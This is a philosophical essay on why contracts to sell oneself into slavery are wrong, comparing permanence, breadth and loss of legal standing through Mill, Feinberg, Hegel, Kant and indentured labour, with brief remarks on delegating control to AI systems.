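# What Is Wrong with Selling Oneself into Slavery: Permanence, Breadth or Loss of Legal Standing, and What the Answer Means for Delegation to AI

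## Mill's objection to selling oneself and the three features it could rest on

A self-enslavement contract is a voluntary agreement by which an adult becomes another person's slave in return for some benefit, such as money for their family or the cancelling of a debt. Pérez Salazar (2021), in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism*, lists self-sale among the ways people became slaves in the ancient world, along with conquest, piracy and insolvency. He describes the Roman emperor Diocletian's ban on free persons selling themselves as a milestone in the long decline of ancient slavery. Courts in liberal states will not uphold such a contract today, and hardly anyone thinks they should.

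It is harder to say why they should not, especially for liberals, who hold that adults may live as they choose so long as they do not harm others. Three features of the contract could justify the objection. The seller cannot undo it (permanence), hands over control of everything (breadth), and afterwards can no longer make legal claims against the master or anyone else (loss of legal standing). Slavery combines all three, so we cannot tell from this example alone which of them makes the contract wrong. Other arrangements have only one or two. People hand over control of parts of their lives to employers, armies, religious orders, doctors and now AI systems. Whether any of these arrangements is wrong for the same reason depends on which feature makes the slave contract wrong.

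The classic discussion is a single paragraph in *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill. Mill calls a contract to sell oneself into slavery "null and void", and approves, although this seems to conflict with the two maxims that open Chapter V. The first is that people are not accountable to society for actions that concern only their own interests, and others may respond to such actions with nothing stronger than advice, instruction, persuasion or avoidance. The second is that society may punish actions that damage the interests of others. Mill extends the liberty of the individual to agreements, so any number of people may settle between them what concerns only them. This seems to cover a man who sells himself to a willing buyer. Mill's allowance for ignorance does not explain the exception. He would let a passer-by seize someone about to step onto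 a bridge he does not know to be unsafe, because that person does not want to fall into the river, but the seller may know exactly what he is getting and want it.

### The passage, phrase by phrase

Mill thinks people should as a rule keep their engagements, but he notes that the laws of probably every country make exceptions. Nobody has to keep an engagement that violates the rights of third parties, and the law sometimes releases people from one because it would injure them. Selling oneself into slavery is his example of the second exception. His first sentence about it only reports the state of law and opinion. His argument starts in the next sentence, where he calls slavery an "extreme case". He does not say what makes it extreme. It could be how long slavery lasts, how much of the seller's life it covers, or how it changes the seller's legal standing.

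He then gives two general reasons for leaving people alone. One is consideration for their liberty. The other is that a man's choices are a sign of what he finds desirable, or at least endurable, and he will on the whole look after his own good best by his own means. Mill argues that the first reason fails when the man sells himself, because he "abdicates his liberty; he foregoes any future use of it, beyond that single act". "Future" suggests permanence, since the seller will never choose again. "Any" suggests breadth, since he keeps no part of his life in which he can still choose. "Abdicates" faintly suggests a loss of standing, since a king who abdicates gives up the office itself along with its powers.

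The evidential reason also fails, because the seller's position has lost "the presumption in its favour" that his voluntarily remaining in it would give. An employee who keeps coming to work gives fresh evidence that the job suits him, or at least that it suits him better than the alternatives. A slave may be content too, but his staying is no evidence of it, because he would have to stay anyway. His continuing consent is missing. Permanence is the most likely cause, since a person who is able to leave renews his consent by staying. Loss of standing could have the same result, however, if a slave could get out only by applying to a court that would not hear him.

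Mill then writes that respect for liberty can never require leaving a man "free not to be free", and that permission to give one's liberty away is not liberty. Taken alone, these claims would also count against taking a job, since anyone who takes one becomes unfree to do things he could do before, though Mill has no objection to jobs. He recognizes that his reasons are "of far wider application" than slavery, but says the necessities of life limit them, because they continually require us to consent to "this and the other limitation" of our freedom without resigning it. The contrast between resigning freedom and limiting it is a contrast of breadth, and it is the clearest sign in the passage that breadth matters to him.

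Mill soon returns to how long a contract should bind. He says that people who have bound themselves to one another should be able to release one another where no third party has a stake. Even without such release, he thinks there are perhaps no contracts, except those about money or money's worth, that should allow "no liberty whatever of retractation" (taking back one's word). He cites the Prussian scholar and statesman Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that engagements involving personal relations or services should never be legally binding beyond a limited time, and that the declared will of either spouse should be enough to end a marriage. Mill finds Humboldt's grounds too simple, because someone who has encouraged another person to build plans on his promise owes that person something, and the children of a marriage have claims as well. But he thinks these obligations should make little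 difference to the legal freedom to leave, however much they matter morally. On this reasoning, a narrow contract of personal service with no way out would trouble him just as a broad one would.

Mill never says which feature is decisive, and he may not have considered the question. Part of the difficulty is that he says little about what liberty is. Lovett, in *Mill on consensual domination*, points out that Mill relies on a short formula, pursuing our own good in our own way, which expresses the negative conception of liberty, on which people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with them. On that conception, it is not obvious that a slave whose indulgent master never gives him an order is "no longer free".

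Later readers have filled the gap in different ways. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, quoted in Sneddon's *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?* (2001), thinks the main reason for the objection is to preserve the person's liberty "to make future choices", which leans towards permanence. C. L. Ten, whose 1980 discussion of Mill appears online as The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, finds the argument unclear and suggests that slavery differs from other bargains because the seller gives up freedom "completely and permanently", which combines breadth and permanence. Sneddon thinks that Mill and Dworkin both looked at the wrong value. A patient may leave treatment decisions to a physician and still rule his own life, whereas a slave has lost the right to rule it, and Sneddon locates the wrong in the loss of that right. This is close to the loss of legal standing, though the right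 he has in mind is a moral one. John Locke had earlier objected to breadth. In lines that Ellerman (2024) quotes, he denied that a man could by consent put himself under the "Absolute, Arbitrary Power of another". His objection concerns how much power the master gets, up to the power to kill, rather than the length of service.

### Three features and four questions

Choosing between these readings means changing one feature while the others stay fixed, and for that the definitions need some care.

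Permanence means that the person who gives up control has no power to take it back, either for life or for a long fixed period. A commitment can last a long time without being permanent. Someone who stays forty years in a job he could leave with a month's notice has always had the power to withdraw, meaning that he could end the arrangement without the other side's consent.

Breadth is how much of a person's life, and how many of their decisions, they hand over. It is total when they keep nothing back. It has to be measured at a single moment, because otherwise it would include permanence. A lifelong duty to work one evening a week adds up to many hours, but on any given day it leaves the person in control of nearly everything. Breadth also includes decisions the other party may make but doesn't. A master who lets his slave choose his own supper has not narrowed the slavery, because he can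 take the choice back tomorrow.

Legal standing is the ability to hold rights, make claims and be heard by a court or other authority. *Voluntary Slavery* (2014), a philosophical article, defines a free person as one who has the legal right to direct his own life, and who may therefore use force, or call on the force of the state, to stop others interfering with it. A person needs standing to call on the state, but can have standing without being fully free in this sense. A prisoner, for example, has lost most of the right to direct his own life but can still sue the prison for ill-treatment. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Pérez Salazar quotes, described slavery as both a status in society and a relation to a master. Standing is part of the status, while permanence and breadth describe the relation.

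Permanence, breadth and loss of legal standing can each occur without the other two. A person could bind himself for life to work one evening a week. He could join an expedition whose leader decides everything but which anyone may leave at any time. Or he could agree to do a little gardening, with the right to quit at any time, on terms that bar him from going to court even if his employer assaults him. The features are not fully independent, though, because the right to quit is worth little without legal standing. If the employer ignores his notice, no court will hear his claim that he gave it.

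Four questions are enough to describe any handover of control in these terms. Here they are for an ordinary job and for slavery.

| Question | An ordinary job | Slavery |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions does the person hand over? | What to do at work, during working hours | All of them, including where to live and with whom |
| For how long? | Until either side gives notice, or to the end of a fixed term | For life, unless the master decides otherwise |
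| Who can end it, and at what cost? | The worker, at the cost of the wage and sometimes of much else | The master alone, by freeing the slave |
| Can the person still bring a claim? | Yes, against the employer as against anyone | No; in law the slave is the master's property |

The answer to the first question gives the breadth of the arrangement, the next two give its permanence, and the last gives the person's standing. The question about ending the arrangement needs its second half because a person may have the right to leave but be unable to use it. A worker in a town with one employer, who rents his house from that employer, may be entitled to resign on Friday but unable to afford it. On this one point, his job is nearer to slavery than the table suggests. Slavery varies in permanence too. Pérez Salazar notes that the Greeks and Romans frequently freed their slaves, and that freedmen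 in Rome could easily become citizens. A Roman slave might therefore serve a shorter term than many employees do, but he still could not withdraw, because the decision to free him was never his.

### Refusing, forbidding and punishing

A state has three legal responses to a self-enslavement contract, and they differ a good deal in how intrusive they are. Courts can refuse to enforce it, so they will not compel the seller to perform or send anyone to bring him back if he leaves. The state can forbid the arrangement, so that officials may break it up even while both parties want it to continue. Or it can punish people for entering into it, as Mill wanted for indentured labour contracts in a letter that Pérez Salazar quotes.

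In *On Liberty*, Mill says that a contract to sell oneself into slavery is void and "neither enforced by law nor by opinion", so the man's neighbours are not to hold him to his word either. *The Principles of Political Economy* lists the same contract among the engagements that "the law refuses to enforce". Neither passage rules out living as another's slave in every respect, year after year, as long as the person keeps choosing to. Ten draws the same conclusion about the argument he offers on Mill's behalf, which leaves people free to become lifelong slaves voluntarily and only denies the contract legal recognition.

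Seen this way, Mill's view looks much less like a lapse into paternalism, the overriding of people's choices for their own good. Ten imagines a man who sells himself, comes to detest his condition after a few years, falls ill from the work and refuses to obey, so the slaveholder goes to court. If the contract is valid, the state must use its sanctions to help the slaveholder harm a man who now objects. This is not clearly harm to others, because the man once consented, or clearly self-harm, because he no longer does. Ten thinks the gravity of the harm is reason enough for the courts to refuse to enforce the contract.

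Refusing to enforce a contract, however, takes away a power that people might want, so it is not the same as leaving them alone. A man who needs a large sum now, and has nothing to offer except his whole future, will find no buyer if he can walk away the morning after he is paid. Refusal therefore blocks the bargain almost as surely as a ban would. Mill openly describes it as "limiting" a person's "power" to dispose of his own lot. Refusal still interferes less than a ban, because it leaves the seller's daily life to him. But the state needs a reason for it, and the question remains which of the three features supplies one.

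### What hangs on the choice

Each feature condemns a different set of arrangements. If the objection rests on permanence, it also applies to any marriage that neither spouse can leave, but not to a life of total obedience that the servant may end at any time. If it rests on breadth, it applies to that total obedience but not to a lifelong promise of one evening a week. If it rests on the loss of legal standing, all-encompassing service for life might be acceptable as long as the servant can still go to court, but a gardener who cannot sue for assault is wronged from his first day. If someone lets an AI system run his finances, correspondence and medical appointments but can switch it off at any time, the arrangement raises a concern on the breadth view but not on the permanence view.

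Perhaps no feature alone is enough to make the contract wrong. Ten's phrase "completely and permanently" suggests this, and he would have courts enforce a "slavery" contract that came up for renewal often and limited what the master could demand. But that example changes both the length and the extent of the service, so it cannot show which change made the contract acceptable. The view that the features make a contract wrong only in combination would also be the most lenient, and it fits poorly with Mill's remark that his reasons apply far beyond the extreme case.

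## Permanence: losing the power to change one's mind

Mill's fullest account of what is wrong with permanent contracts is in the last chapter of *The Principles of Political Economy*, not in *On Liberty*. The chapter is about when governments should interfere in people's affairs. His general rule is that governments should leave people alone, partly because people understand their own business better than officials do and care about it more. One exception is when a person tries "to decide irrevocably now" what will be best for him at some distant time.

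### Choices made before the experience

Mill thinks we can trust people's judgement of their own interest when it rests on experience, especially present experience. As in *On Liberty*, staying in a position is evidence that it suits someone only if they could have left. If a housekeeper has irrevocably signed on for life, our only evidence that the job suits her is her signature, which she gave before she knew what the work was like. Mill calls such evidence "commonly next to null", particularly if she signed when young.

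He limits the argument to contracts in which a person agrees to go on doing something for ever or for a prolonged period, not agreements to do "some one thing". The argument does not depend on how much the person hands over. A man who promises to play the organ every Sunday until he dies, with no way out, has removed the evidence of his continuing consent just as someone who sells himself into slavery has.

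Mill's example is marriage, "the most important of all cases of engagement for life", and Pérez Salazar finds it surprising that he does not mention slavery here. The choice makes sense given Mill's other writings. In a private essay of about 1832, written for Harriet Taylor, whom he later married, he had argued that a marriage should last only as long as the parties wish it to. In *The Subjection of Women* he wrote that a husband could use the law or physical force to bring back a wife who had left him. However, the example does not isolate permanence from other losses. A husband also took his wife's property and had sole legal rights over the children, so a wife who could not leave had lost a great deal besides the power to leave.

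Pérez Salazar treats the problem as one of missing information. However rational a person is, he cannot know how his circumstances will change, or how the master will interpret the contract in years to come. This suggests letting people try the arrangement first. If the housekeeper works happily for ten years with the right to leave, and only then signs for life, she has plenty of experience, but only of a post she could leave, under an employer who knew that. Once she has signed, he no longer has to treat her well in order to keep her, so the ten good years are weaker evidence of how he will treat her afterwards than they seem.

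Mill wants courts to refuse to uphold permanent contracts whose obligations the person could not competently judge. If they uphold any others, they should make sure that the person signed with foresight and deliberation, and an impartial authority should be able to release anyone who makes a sufficient case. The person still could not withdraw at will, because the authority decides, and someone who has lost legal standing could not apply for release at all.

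### When the seller no longer wants to serve

Mill's argument gives us a reason to stop presuming that the contract is good for the person who signed it, but it does not explain why a court should side with him once he wants to leave. C. L. Ten finds a reason in the case of a slave who comes to hate his condition and whose master asks the court to make him obey. Ten suggests that Mill may want to count at least some harms of this kind, which the victim once agreed to but no longer does, as harm to others against their will. If so, a court that turns the slaveholder away is refusing to help one man harm another, rather than overriding anyone's choice for his own good.

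If present unwillingness were all that mattered, this argument would also rule out making reluctant borrowers repay their loans, which courts do. But Ten notes that preventing harm to others is necessary but not sufficient to justify interference. We still have to weigh the advantages and disadvantages, and with perpetual slavery the gravity of the harm settles the matter. The harm is grave partly because of how long the slavery lasts and partly because of what the master may do in the meantime, which is a matter of breadth.

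The same mixture explains why the renewable contract that Ten would enforce must also limit the master's demands. However short the interval between renewals, a slave may change his mind just after renewing. The master then holds power over an unwilling man until the next renewal, and the limits make that period bearable.

Ten is clear that giving up freedom is not in itself the objection. People trade freedom for income and comfort all the time, and Mill said nothing against such exchanges. He thought Mormon polygamy directly infringed the principle of liberty, yet he opposed intervening against it because the women entered it voluntarily. In *On Liberty* he attached the condition that those dissatisfied with the community must be free to leave it, as we would expect if permanence was his main concern.

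Pérez Salazar calls Ten's distinction between permanent and temporary servitude valid but insufficient, because Mill also condemned the fixed-term contracts that tied Chinese labourers to particular employers. He thinks Mill was also worried about the damage that servile labour does to a free economy. Mill may well have been, but the example does not require this reading. The labourers' contracts ended after some years, but the men could not leave before then, and Mill's section on irrevocable engagements covers those made "for a prolonged period" as well as for ever. The example does rule out the idea that any term short of a lifetime is harmless.

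### Feinberg's sliding standard

In *Harm to Self*, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986) approaches permanence by looking at the moment of signing. He holds that others may interfere with an adult's choice about his own life, even one that is bad for him, only when it is not voluntary enough to count as his own. Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005) lists what makes a choice less than fully voluntary on this view: coercion, a mistake about relevant facts, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, faulty reasoning, or lack of careful thought.

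The more dangerous a choice is, and the harder to undo, the closer it must come to being fully voluntary before others have to allow it. If a man is about to spread cherry jam on his toast in the belief that it is strawberry, we may tell him, but we have no business stopping him. If he is about to pour arsenic on his eggs, we should stop him until we know that he understands what he is doing. Feinberg treats irrevocable harm with special care because we can be mistaken about whether a choice was voluntary, and we can correct that mistake later only if the harm is repairable.

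Selling oneself into slavery is both total and irrevocable, so Feinberg demands a higher standard of voluntariness for it than for any other agreement, except perhaps suicide pacts and requests for euthanasia. Testing whether each seller met that standard would be slow, expensive and unreliable, and some mentally ill people would end up enslaved. He therefore thinks the state might be justified in presuming that no such agreement is voluntary enough, even though that presumption would wrongly exclude a few people who knew exactly what they were doing.

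On this view permanence raises the standard of voluntariness but is not wrong in itself, and somebody could in principle meet that standard. Feinberg imagines a sane and generous person who sells himself for ten million dollars, paid in advance, to support a sick widow's children or medical research, and he thinks such a choice could be fully voluntary. He still finds reasons for courts not to help the buyer. If the slave ran away, enforcement would mean hunting him down, bringing him back in irons and prosecuting anyone who had sheltered him, which would demoralise the public and harm the interests of third parties. These harms arise only if the slave changes his mind, so Feinberg, like Ten, refuses to enforce the contract because of what would happen then.

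Arneson doubts that voluntariness matters so much. People can make a series of careful, fully voluntary choices that each end in disaster, so he thinks voluntary choice is a tool that we should sometimes put aside. The doubt is particularly strong for permanent contracts, because no amount of care in signing can supply the experience that Mill thought necessary. Feinberg believes that a good enough decision at the start can settle the matter for life, whereas Mill thinks that even a careful decision at the start is the wrong kind of evidence about distant years.

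### An illustration: how long does the person serve unwillingly?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the power to withdraw. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of how often people regret anything. Suppose that a person is willing when he signs, that regret arrives at a constant rate of h a year, and that once it has arrived it stays. The chance that he has come to regret the contract by time t is then 1 − e^(−ht). Adding up that chance over a term of T years, by integrating it from 0 to T, gives the time that he can expect to serve unwillingly:

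T − (1 − e^(−hT))/h

Let h be 0.1, so that regret arrives after ten years on average. The table compares four contracts. In the renewable ones, he renews as long as he is willing and otherwise leaves at the end of the current period.

| Contract | Expected years of service | Expected unwilling years | Unwilling share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years with no way out | 30 | 20.5 | 68% |
| 5 years, once | 5 | 1.1 | 21% |
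| 5 years at a time, for up to 30 years | 12.1 | 2.6 | 21% |
| 1 year at a time, for up to 30 years | 10.0 | 0.5 | 5% |

The last figure, 0.48, is the expected number of years he begins willingly, about ten, multiplied by the average unwilling time in each, about 0.048 years. Such a year can include unwilling time because regret may arrive before it ends.

The contracts in the first and last rows can both last thirty years, and about one person in twenty serves the full term under either because he never regrets the arrangement in that time. For everyone else, the difference between 20.5 and 0.5 unwilling years comes from being able to stop, so the length of service matters much less than whether the person can end it. By the formula, doubling a short fixed term roughly quadruples the unwilling time, and nearly every year added to a very long one is unwilling. This is a reason to limit how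 long a service contract can bind someone, as some statutes do.

The size of the gap depends on the invented rate, h. If h is 0.01, the thirty-year contract yields about 4 unwilling years and the yearly one about 0.13. In practice nobody knows their own rate when they sign, which is Mill's point. The rate may not be constant either, since many people who regret a commitment do so early. The model also counts a slave as willing if he has persuaded himself to like his life because he has no other. And it assumes that people who want to leave on the renewal date can, which may not be true of a worker with nowhere else to go, or of a firm that can no longer run without its AI system.

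The formula does not include breadth. It gives the same 20.5 years for the slave and for the man who promised to play the organ on Sundays for thirty years, although the organist would be bound against his will only on Sundays. If we think the slave's contract is much worse, the length of time he is unwilling cannot be the whole reason.

Arneson explains that, on Feinberg's view, later regret does not make a choice less voluntary. Young people may choose to smoke voluntarily even though they know that older smokers tend to regret having started. Similarly, a debt contract is not void just because the borrower will later think it unwise. So even if someone will probably serve for twenty years against his wishes, that does not by itself show that courts should release him. We also need a reason for treating forced service differently from other things that people regret.

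### Irreversible acts and duties that one cannot end

Liberals allow adults to do many things that they can never undo. A woman may have herself sterilised, a man may give a kidney to a stranger, and many liberals would add that a person may end his own life. If the only objection to selling oneself were that the seller cannot reverse the sale, it would apply to all of these acts. Feinberg makes this point against the idea that the law should protect people's future freedom. Death ends a person's freedom altogether, so the law would have to forbid all suicide. As Arneson had noted in earlier work, it would also have to forbid cigarettes and fried food, because they shorten the time in which people could be free.

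Mill's contrast between doing "some one thing" and continuing to do something helps distinguish selling oneself into slavery from donating a kidney. A donor may regret his gift for the rest of his life, but after the operation no one requires anything more of him, and he keeps control over everything he does next. Someone who has sold himself is bound every day by another person's claim on what he does, and if he refuses, the master must use force or ask the state to do so. The donation has irreversible effects, whereas the sale creates a continuing duty that the seller cannot end. Liberals respect a completed donation, but they do not hold people to a promise to undergo irreversible surgery. A donor who has agreed to give a kidney next month may change his mind on the way to the operating theatre.

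The distinction does not depend on how much a person loses. Suicide takes away more years than any term of service, so someone who cares mainly about the size of the loss, as Arneson does, will not accept that the finished act is less objectionable. He describes a young man who wants to die because of some disappointment, perhaps because somebody else adopted the rabbit he wanted, and who knows that he would get over it. Feinberg's principles leave him free to kill himself. Arneson thinks that something has gone radically wrong here, because people have a duty to make something worthwhile of their lives. On his view, the objection to both the suicide and the slave contract would be that they waste a life. That objection does not depend on permanence, since it would apply equally to someone who wasted his life while free to stop.

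Debts pose a different difficulty, because liberals are happy for courts to enforce a thirty-year mortgage even though it is a continuing duty that the borrower cannot end at will. Mill made an exception for contracts about money, with good reason. The borrower can earn the money in any lawful way or sell the house, and the bank has no say in how he spends his time. If he cannot repay, a bankruptcy court may release him, much as Mill's impartial authority would. Feinberg mentions another narrow duty that binds one's future self, in which a person sells a business and agrees not to open a competitor in the same city. So the permanence objection applies most clearly to duties of personal service, in which someone else goes on directing what the person does.

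To test the distinction from the other side, suppose a surgeon could make a person permanently obedient to someone else and content to be so. Like the kidney donor, the patient undergoes the operation once and afterwards owes no duty that anyone has to enforce. He never regrets it, so his expected unwilling time is zero. Yet this hardly seems better than an ordinary slave contract, under which he could at least come to resent his master. Ten's argument gives no reason to object, because there is no unwilling person for the courts to protect. Feinberg would probably allow the operation if the choice were voluntary enough, since he says the same about people with uncontrollable rages or chronic suicidal depression who choose brain surgery knowing that it may leave them docile and unable to start any project of their own.

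Mill's argument does better here. The patient's contentment is not evidence that the arrangement suits him, because he would be content whatever his master did. Both the operation and the slave contract take away the person's power to reconsider. After the operation he can no longer form the wish to leave, and under the contract he cannot act on it. The donor keeps this power. It therefore seems better to draw the line between acts that leave a person able to direct his later life and acts that permanently give that ability to someone else, though most cases fall on the same side as under Mill's wording.

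### Binding one's later self on purpose

Sometimes people want to lose the power to change their minds, because they expect to change them for the worse. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. Since the 1980s, American psychiatric patients have been able to write advance directives in which they say how they want doctors to treat them if they become ill, or name someone to decide for them. Some patients want a stronger kind, called a self-binding directive or Ulysses contract, in which they tell doctors to treat them even if they refuse at the time. Dutch law has provided for these since 2008. A typical writer might be a woman with bipolar disorder who knows that when a manic episode begins she will feel wonderful, stop taking her medication and spend her savings.

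In *Second thoughts*, Radden (1994) addresses the general question behind self-binding directives, that of revoking decisions about one's own future. If a person's present self must always keep the power to change their mind, these directives should be as void as slave contracts. Doctors who follow one are treating a patient who objects, with the law behind them, and this looks like the situation in which Ten wanted the courts to refuse their help.

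There is little conflict when the episode has left the woman unable to make a competent decision. Feinberg compares this to a man who asks a friend to wake him at five and ignore his protests. At five, the friend may give more weight to the clear-headed request than to the sleepy one. The case is harder when a patient's thinking is already changing but she would still pass the usual test of competence. Defenders of the directives reply that she may be less competent than when she wrote the document, even if she is above the threshold both times, and that the illness threatens what she cares about most. Feinberg goes further and thinks the earlier choice should govern even when the later one is equally voluntary, provided the person expressly gave up the right to revoke it.

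This last step is hard to accept in general, since it would also bind the careful seller to his master, subject only to the costs of catching him. A better defence of the directive is that the woman, unlike a slave who regrets his sale, regains her power to withdraw. When the episode passes, she can tear up the document or rewrite it in light of how the treatment went, and the doctors gain nothing from holding her to it. She suspends her power to change her mind for a few weeks, in conditions she chose, and each episode gives her new experience by which to judge the arrangement.

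It therefore matters who decides that the episode is over. If the woman could cancel the directive only when her doctors agreed that she was well, she would have handed them her power to withdraw, and a series of cautious doctors could keep it from her for years. A fixed time limit and an assessment by someone independent of the treating team would guard against this. Both are close to the precautions Mill wanted for any permanent engagement the law upholds.

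Some writers would deal with conflicts between an earlier and a later choice by denying that the same person made both. Donald Regan, whose argument Ten sets out in order to resist it, applies this to a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet and has a serious accident. If the accident turns her into someone who would no longer risk her future for small present pleasures, then in the relevant respect she is a different person, and the rider harmed someone else. Regan draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that identity over time depends on how closely a person's psychology at different times is connected, but Regan's test is narrower, since a change in one attitude is enough. Applied to slavery, it would make the objection to permanence very simple, because a young man who sells himself for life would be selling someone else, the older man who will hate being a slave.

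Ten thinks the theory fails once we ask how many people there are. Regan accepts that a man who embezzles and commits an assault at about the same time may, a decade later, have become honest but remained violent, and that we should then punish him for the assault but not the embezzlement. Ten points out that we can say this of one man, but if there are two, we cannot imprison the assailant without also imprisoning the honest man who shares his body. Similarly, if the state punishes the motorcyclist for endangering her later self, it may prevent her from keeping promises that have nothing to do with helmets, and so punish an innocent promise-maker.

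He also shows that the theory justifies protecting people in the wrong cases. If the crash kills the rider, no later self ever exists, so she has harmed nobody but herself. On Regan's account, the state could therefore intervene to prevent a broken leg that she would live to regret, but not to prevent her death. Helmets turn some deaths into injuries, so requiring them would increase the number of later selves who suffer harm.

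This objection about death does not apply to slavery, because the slave is alive to regret his sale, but the problem of counting people still does. If the man who now hates his servitude is not the man who signed, it is unclear why he should keep his predecessor's savings or stay married to his predecessor's wife. Promises of every kind would lapse whenever the person who made them changed enough. Feinberg similarly objects that a reformed criminal can repent of his crime only if he is the one who committed it. Ten's own argument does not need a second person, only one man who once agreed, no longer agrees, and would suffer grave harm if the court compelled him.

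Parfit's example comes closest to supporting the theory. A young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks. Years later he has lost his ideals, as he feared he would, and begs her to revoke it. Feinberg thinks her promise still binds her, because it was meant to guard against exactly this change of heart, but he allows that she might rightly break it out of pity if keeping it would make her husband permanently miserable. The husband is no longer rich, but he may live where he likes and work for whom he likes. If he had instead bound himself to work for the peasants for life, keeping the promise would require his wife to help bring him back every time he left the land.

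## Breadth: handing over everything rather than something

Mill's hostility to the fixed-term contracts of Chinese labourers is hard to reconcile with the view that permanence was his main objection to selling oneself. Schwan (2013), in *J. S. Mill on Coolie Labour and Voluntary Slavery*, argues that *On Liberty* needs a different interpretation, because standard interpretations assume that permanence is part of the objection, whereas Mill in his correspondence also called voluntary "coolie" contracts a form of slavery. ("Coolie" was a nineteenth-century term, now offensive, for hired workers from China and India.)

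### Mill's letter to Henry George

The main evidence is a letter of 23 October 1869, now in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVII*. Henry George, a Californian journalist later famous for proposing a single tax on land, had written an article about Chinese immigration and asked for Mill's opinion. Mill agreed that large-scale immigration would lower American wages. He doubted that this justified keeping people out by force, because most of the migrants went home and American schools might in time raise the living standards of those who stayed.

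Mill did think one restriction was "absolutely called for". He wanted strict laws against bringing in labourers "under contracts binding them to the service of particular persons", since such obligations "are a form of compulsory labour, that is, of slavery". He knew that people made these contracts even though they had no legal force, so he suggested telling the immigrants that they were free to ignore them, and perhaps making it a crime to enter into one. Two months before Mill wrote this, an editorial in Harper's Weekly had defined a coolie as a Chinese slave "bound for a longer or shorter time", as if the length made no difference. Mill compared Chinese contract labour to slavery again in later letters.

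The letter is weaker evidence than it looks. Mill was giving advice about immigration, with wages in mind, and he hoped the ban would reduce it. He does not mention how long the contracts lasted, so we cannot tell whether he thought the length irrelevant or simply did not consider it. In any case, permanence also covers long fixed terms that a person cannot leave, and the word "compulsory" describes such terms well. Whether breadth better explains Mill's verdict depends on what the labourers had agreed to.

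### What an indenture contained

The best-documented contracts of this kind are the indentures under which Indians went to work on British colonial plantations after the abolition of slavery. According to Hui and Kambhampati's *The Political Economy of Indian Indentured Labor in the Nineteenth Century* (2024), workers signed before leaving home and could not change employer or move elsewhere until the term ended. Their monthly wage was fixed for the term at between 8 and 20 shillings, depending on the colony. They also received food, lodging and the promise of a passage home. The term was usually three to five years, according to *The Agreement and the Girmitiya*, a legal history note in the *Harvard Law Review*. Estimates of how many Indians left between 1834 and 1917 range from 1.3 million to about two million.

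The system developed because workers left when they could. In 1806 British officials brought almost 200 Chinese labourers to Trinidad, and within three years all but 22 had left. When slavery ended in the 1830s, planters complained that the people they had enslaved could now live on what they grew and did not need plantation wages. On 1 August 1834, the day abolition took effect, 39 Indians arrived in Mauritius, and the colony soon passed laws to keep such workers. One clause punished unemployment with forced labour or prison, so a labourer who walked off his plantation risked either. Another renewed contracts automatically, and a third punished organising with six months' hard labour.

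The fixed term was therefore less of a limit than it appears. A self-renewing contract can go on indefinitely, and many labourers qualified for their passage home only after ten years on the plantations. They also could not easily complain. *The Agreement and the Girmitiya* recounts that officials who investigated abuses treated Indian witnesses as ignorant and deceitful, except when they spoke in front of their overseers.

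In Britain, Lord John Russell, who favoured the migration, insisted that workers should be free to make whatever contracts they thought good for them. But the Conservative statesman Robert Peel thought that indenture put them in a situation "very little removed from that of slavery".

Even so, the labourers had handed over much less than a slave does. The contract set their wage and sent them to do plantation work, and Hui and Kambhampati think it left them some room to negotiate. If Mill was right to call this slavery, a contract can be slavery without handing over everything. His letter is a problem both for the view that only total submission is wrong and for the view that only lifelong submission is. It best fits the view that the wrong lies in being unable to leave.

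*The Principles of Political Economy* contains better evidence for breadth. In the chapter on slavery, Mill says that slaves own only what the master chooses to give them, and only until he chooses to take it back. He calls villenage, the condition of the medieval serf, a "mitigated form" of slavery, in which custom more or less limited what the lord could demand. Serfdom, like slavery, normally lasted for life and passed to the children. It differed in how much the lord could demand, and Mill evidently thought this limit made the serf's condition better.

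### Hegel and Kant on limited service

In section 67 of the *Philosophy of Right* (1820), G. W. F. Hegel allows a person to hand over particular things he produces, and the use of his abilities for a limited time. But Hegel argues that if he handed over all his time and everything he produced, he would make his personality someone else's property.

Hegel supports this by comparing people with things. If I lend you a field for the summer, I still own it, but if you have full use of it forever, nothing is left of my ownership. He thinks the same is true of a person's powers. We can distinguish their use from the powers themselves, and so from the person, only while that use is limited. He adds that an Athenian slave may have had lighter and more intellectual work than a modern servant, but was still a slave because the whole range of his activity belonged to his master.

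"The whole of his time" could mean every hour of the day or every year of his life, and Hegel does not separate the two. A man who sold everything except his Sunday afternoons would pass the test because he kept something back, but his life would be almost the same as a slave's. Hegel could reply that the man must keep enough for it to count, but the comparison with the field does not show how much is enough.

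Immanuel Kant, in the Doctrine of Right, the first part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), is more concerned with what the master may demand. He imagines someone who agrees, in return for wages, board or protection, to do permissible work with no fixed amount. Kant thinks this person would actually be a slave, though he may seem to be only a subordinate. A master who may use someone's powers as he pleases may use them up, until the person dies or despairs, as happened to slaves on the sugar islands. The worker would have given himself away as property, and Kant believes no contract can do that, because the worker would cease to be a person. Kant concludes that people may hire themselves out only for work that is fixed in both kind and amount.

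We need to limit both the kind of thing handed over and the amount. The kind of work on the sugar islands was fixed, since the slaves grew and cut cane, but nothing limited the amount. In the Bible, Herod promises Salome anything she asks for, up to half his kingdom. His promise limits the amount but not the kind, so she can ask for the head of John the Baptist.

Kant's test, taken strictly, would condemn most jobs, because hardly any employment contract lists every task. The economist Ronald Coase, in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), thought leaving tasks open was the point of employing people. The contract limits the employer's power, and within those limits the employer gives directions as needed. Coase remarked that a contract with no such limits would be voluntary slavery. So "determinate" is better understood to mean that the worker can tell in advance the worst the employer could properly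 ask.

### Number, importance and discretion

Breadth covers how many decisions a person hands over, how important they are, and how much discretion the other party has in making them.

The number of decisions handed over is the least informative measure of breadth. A film director may decide where an actor stands, what he says and how he holds his cup, hundreds of times a day, and few people would think this makes the actor less free. Counting is also somewhat arbitrary, since choosing what to have for dinner could count as one decision or six.

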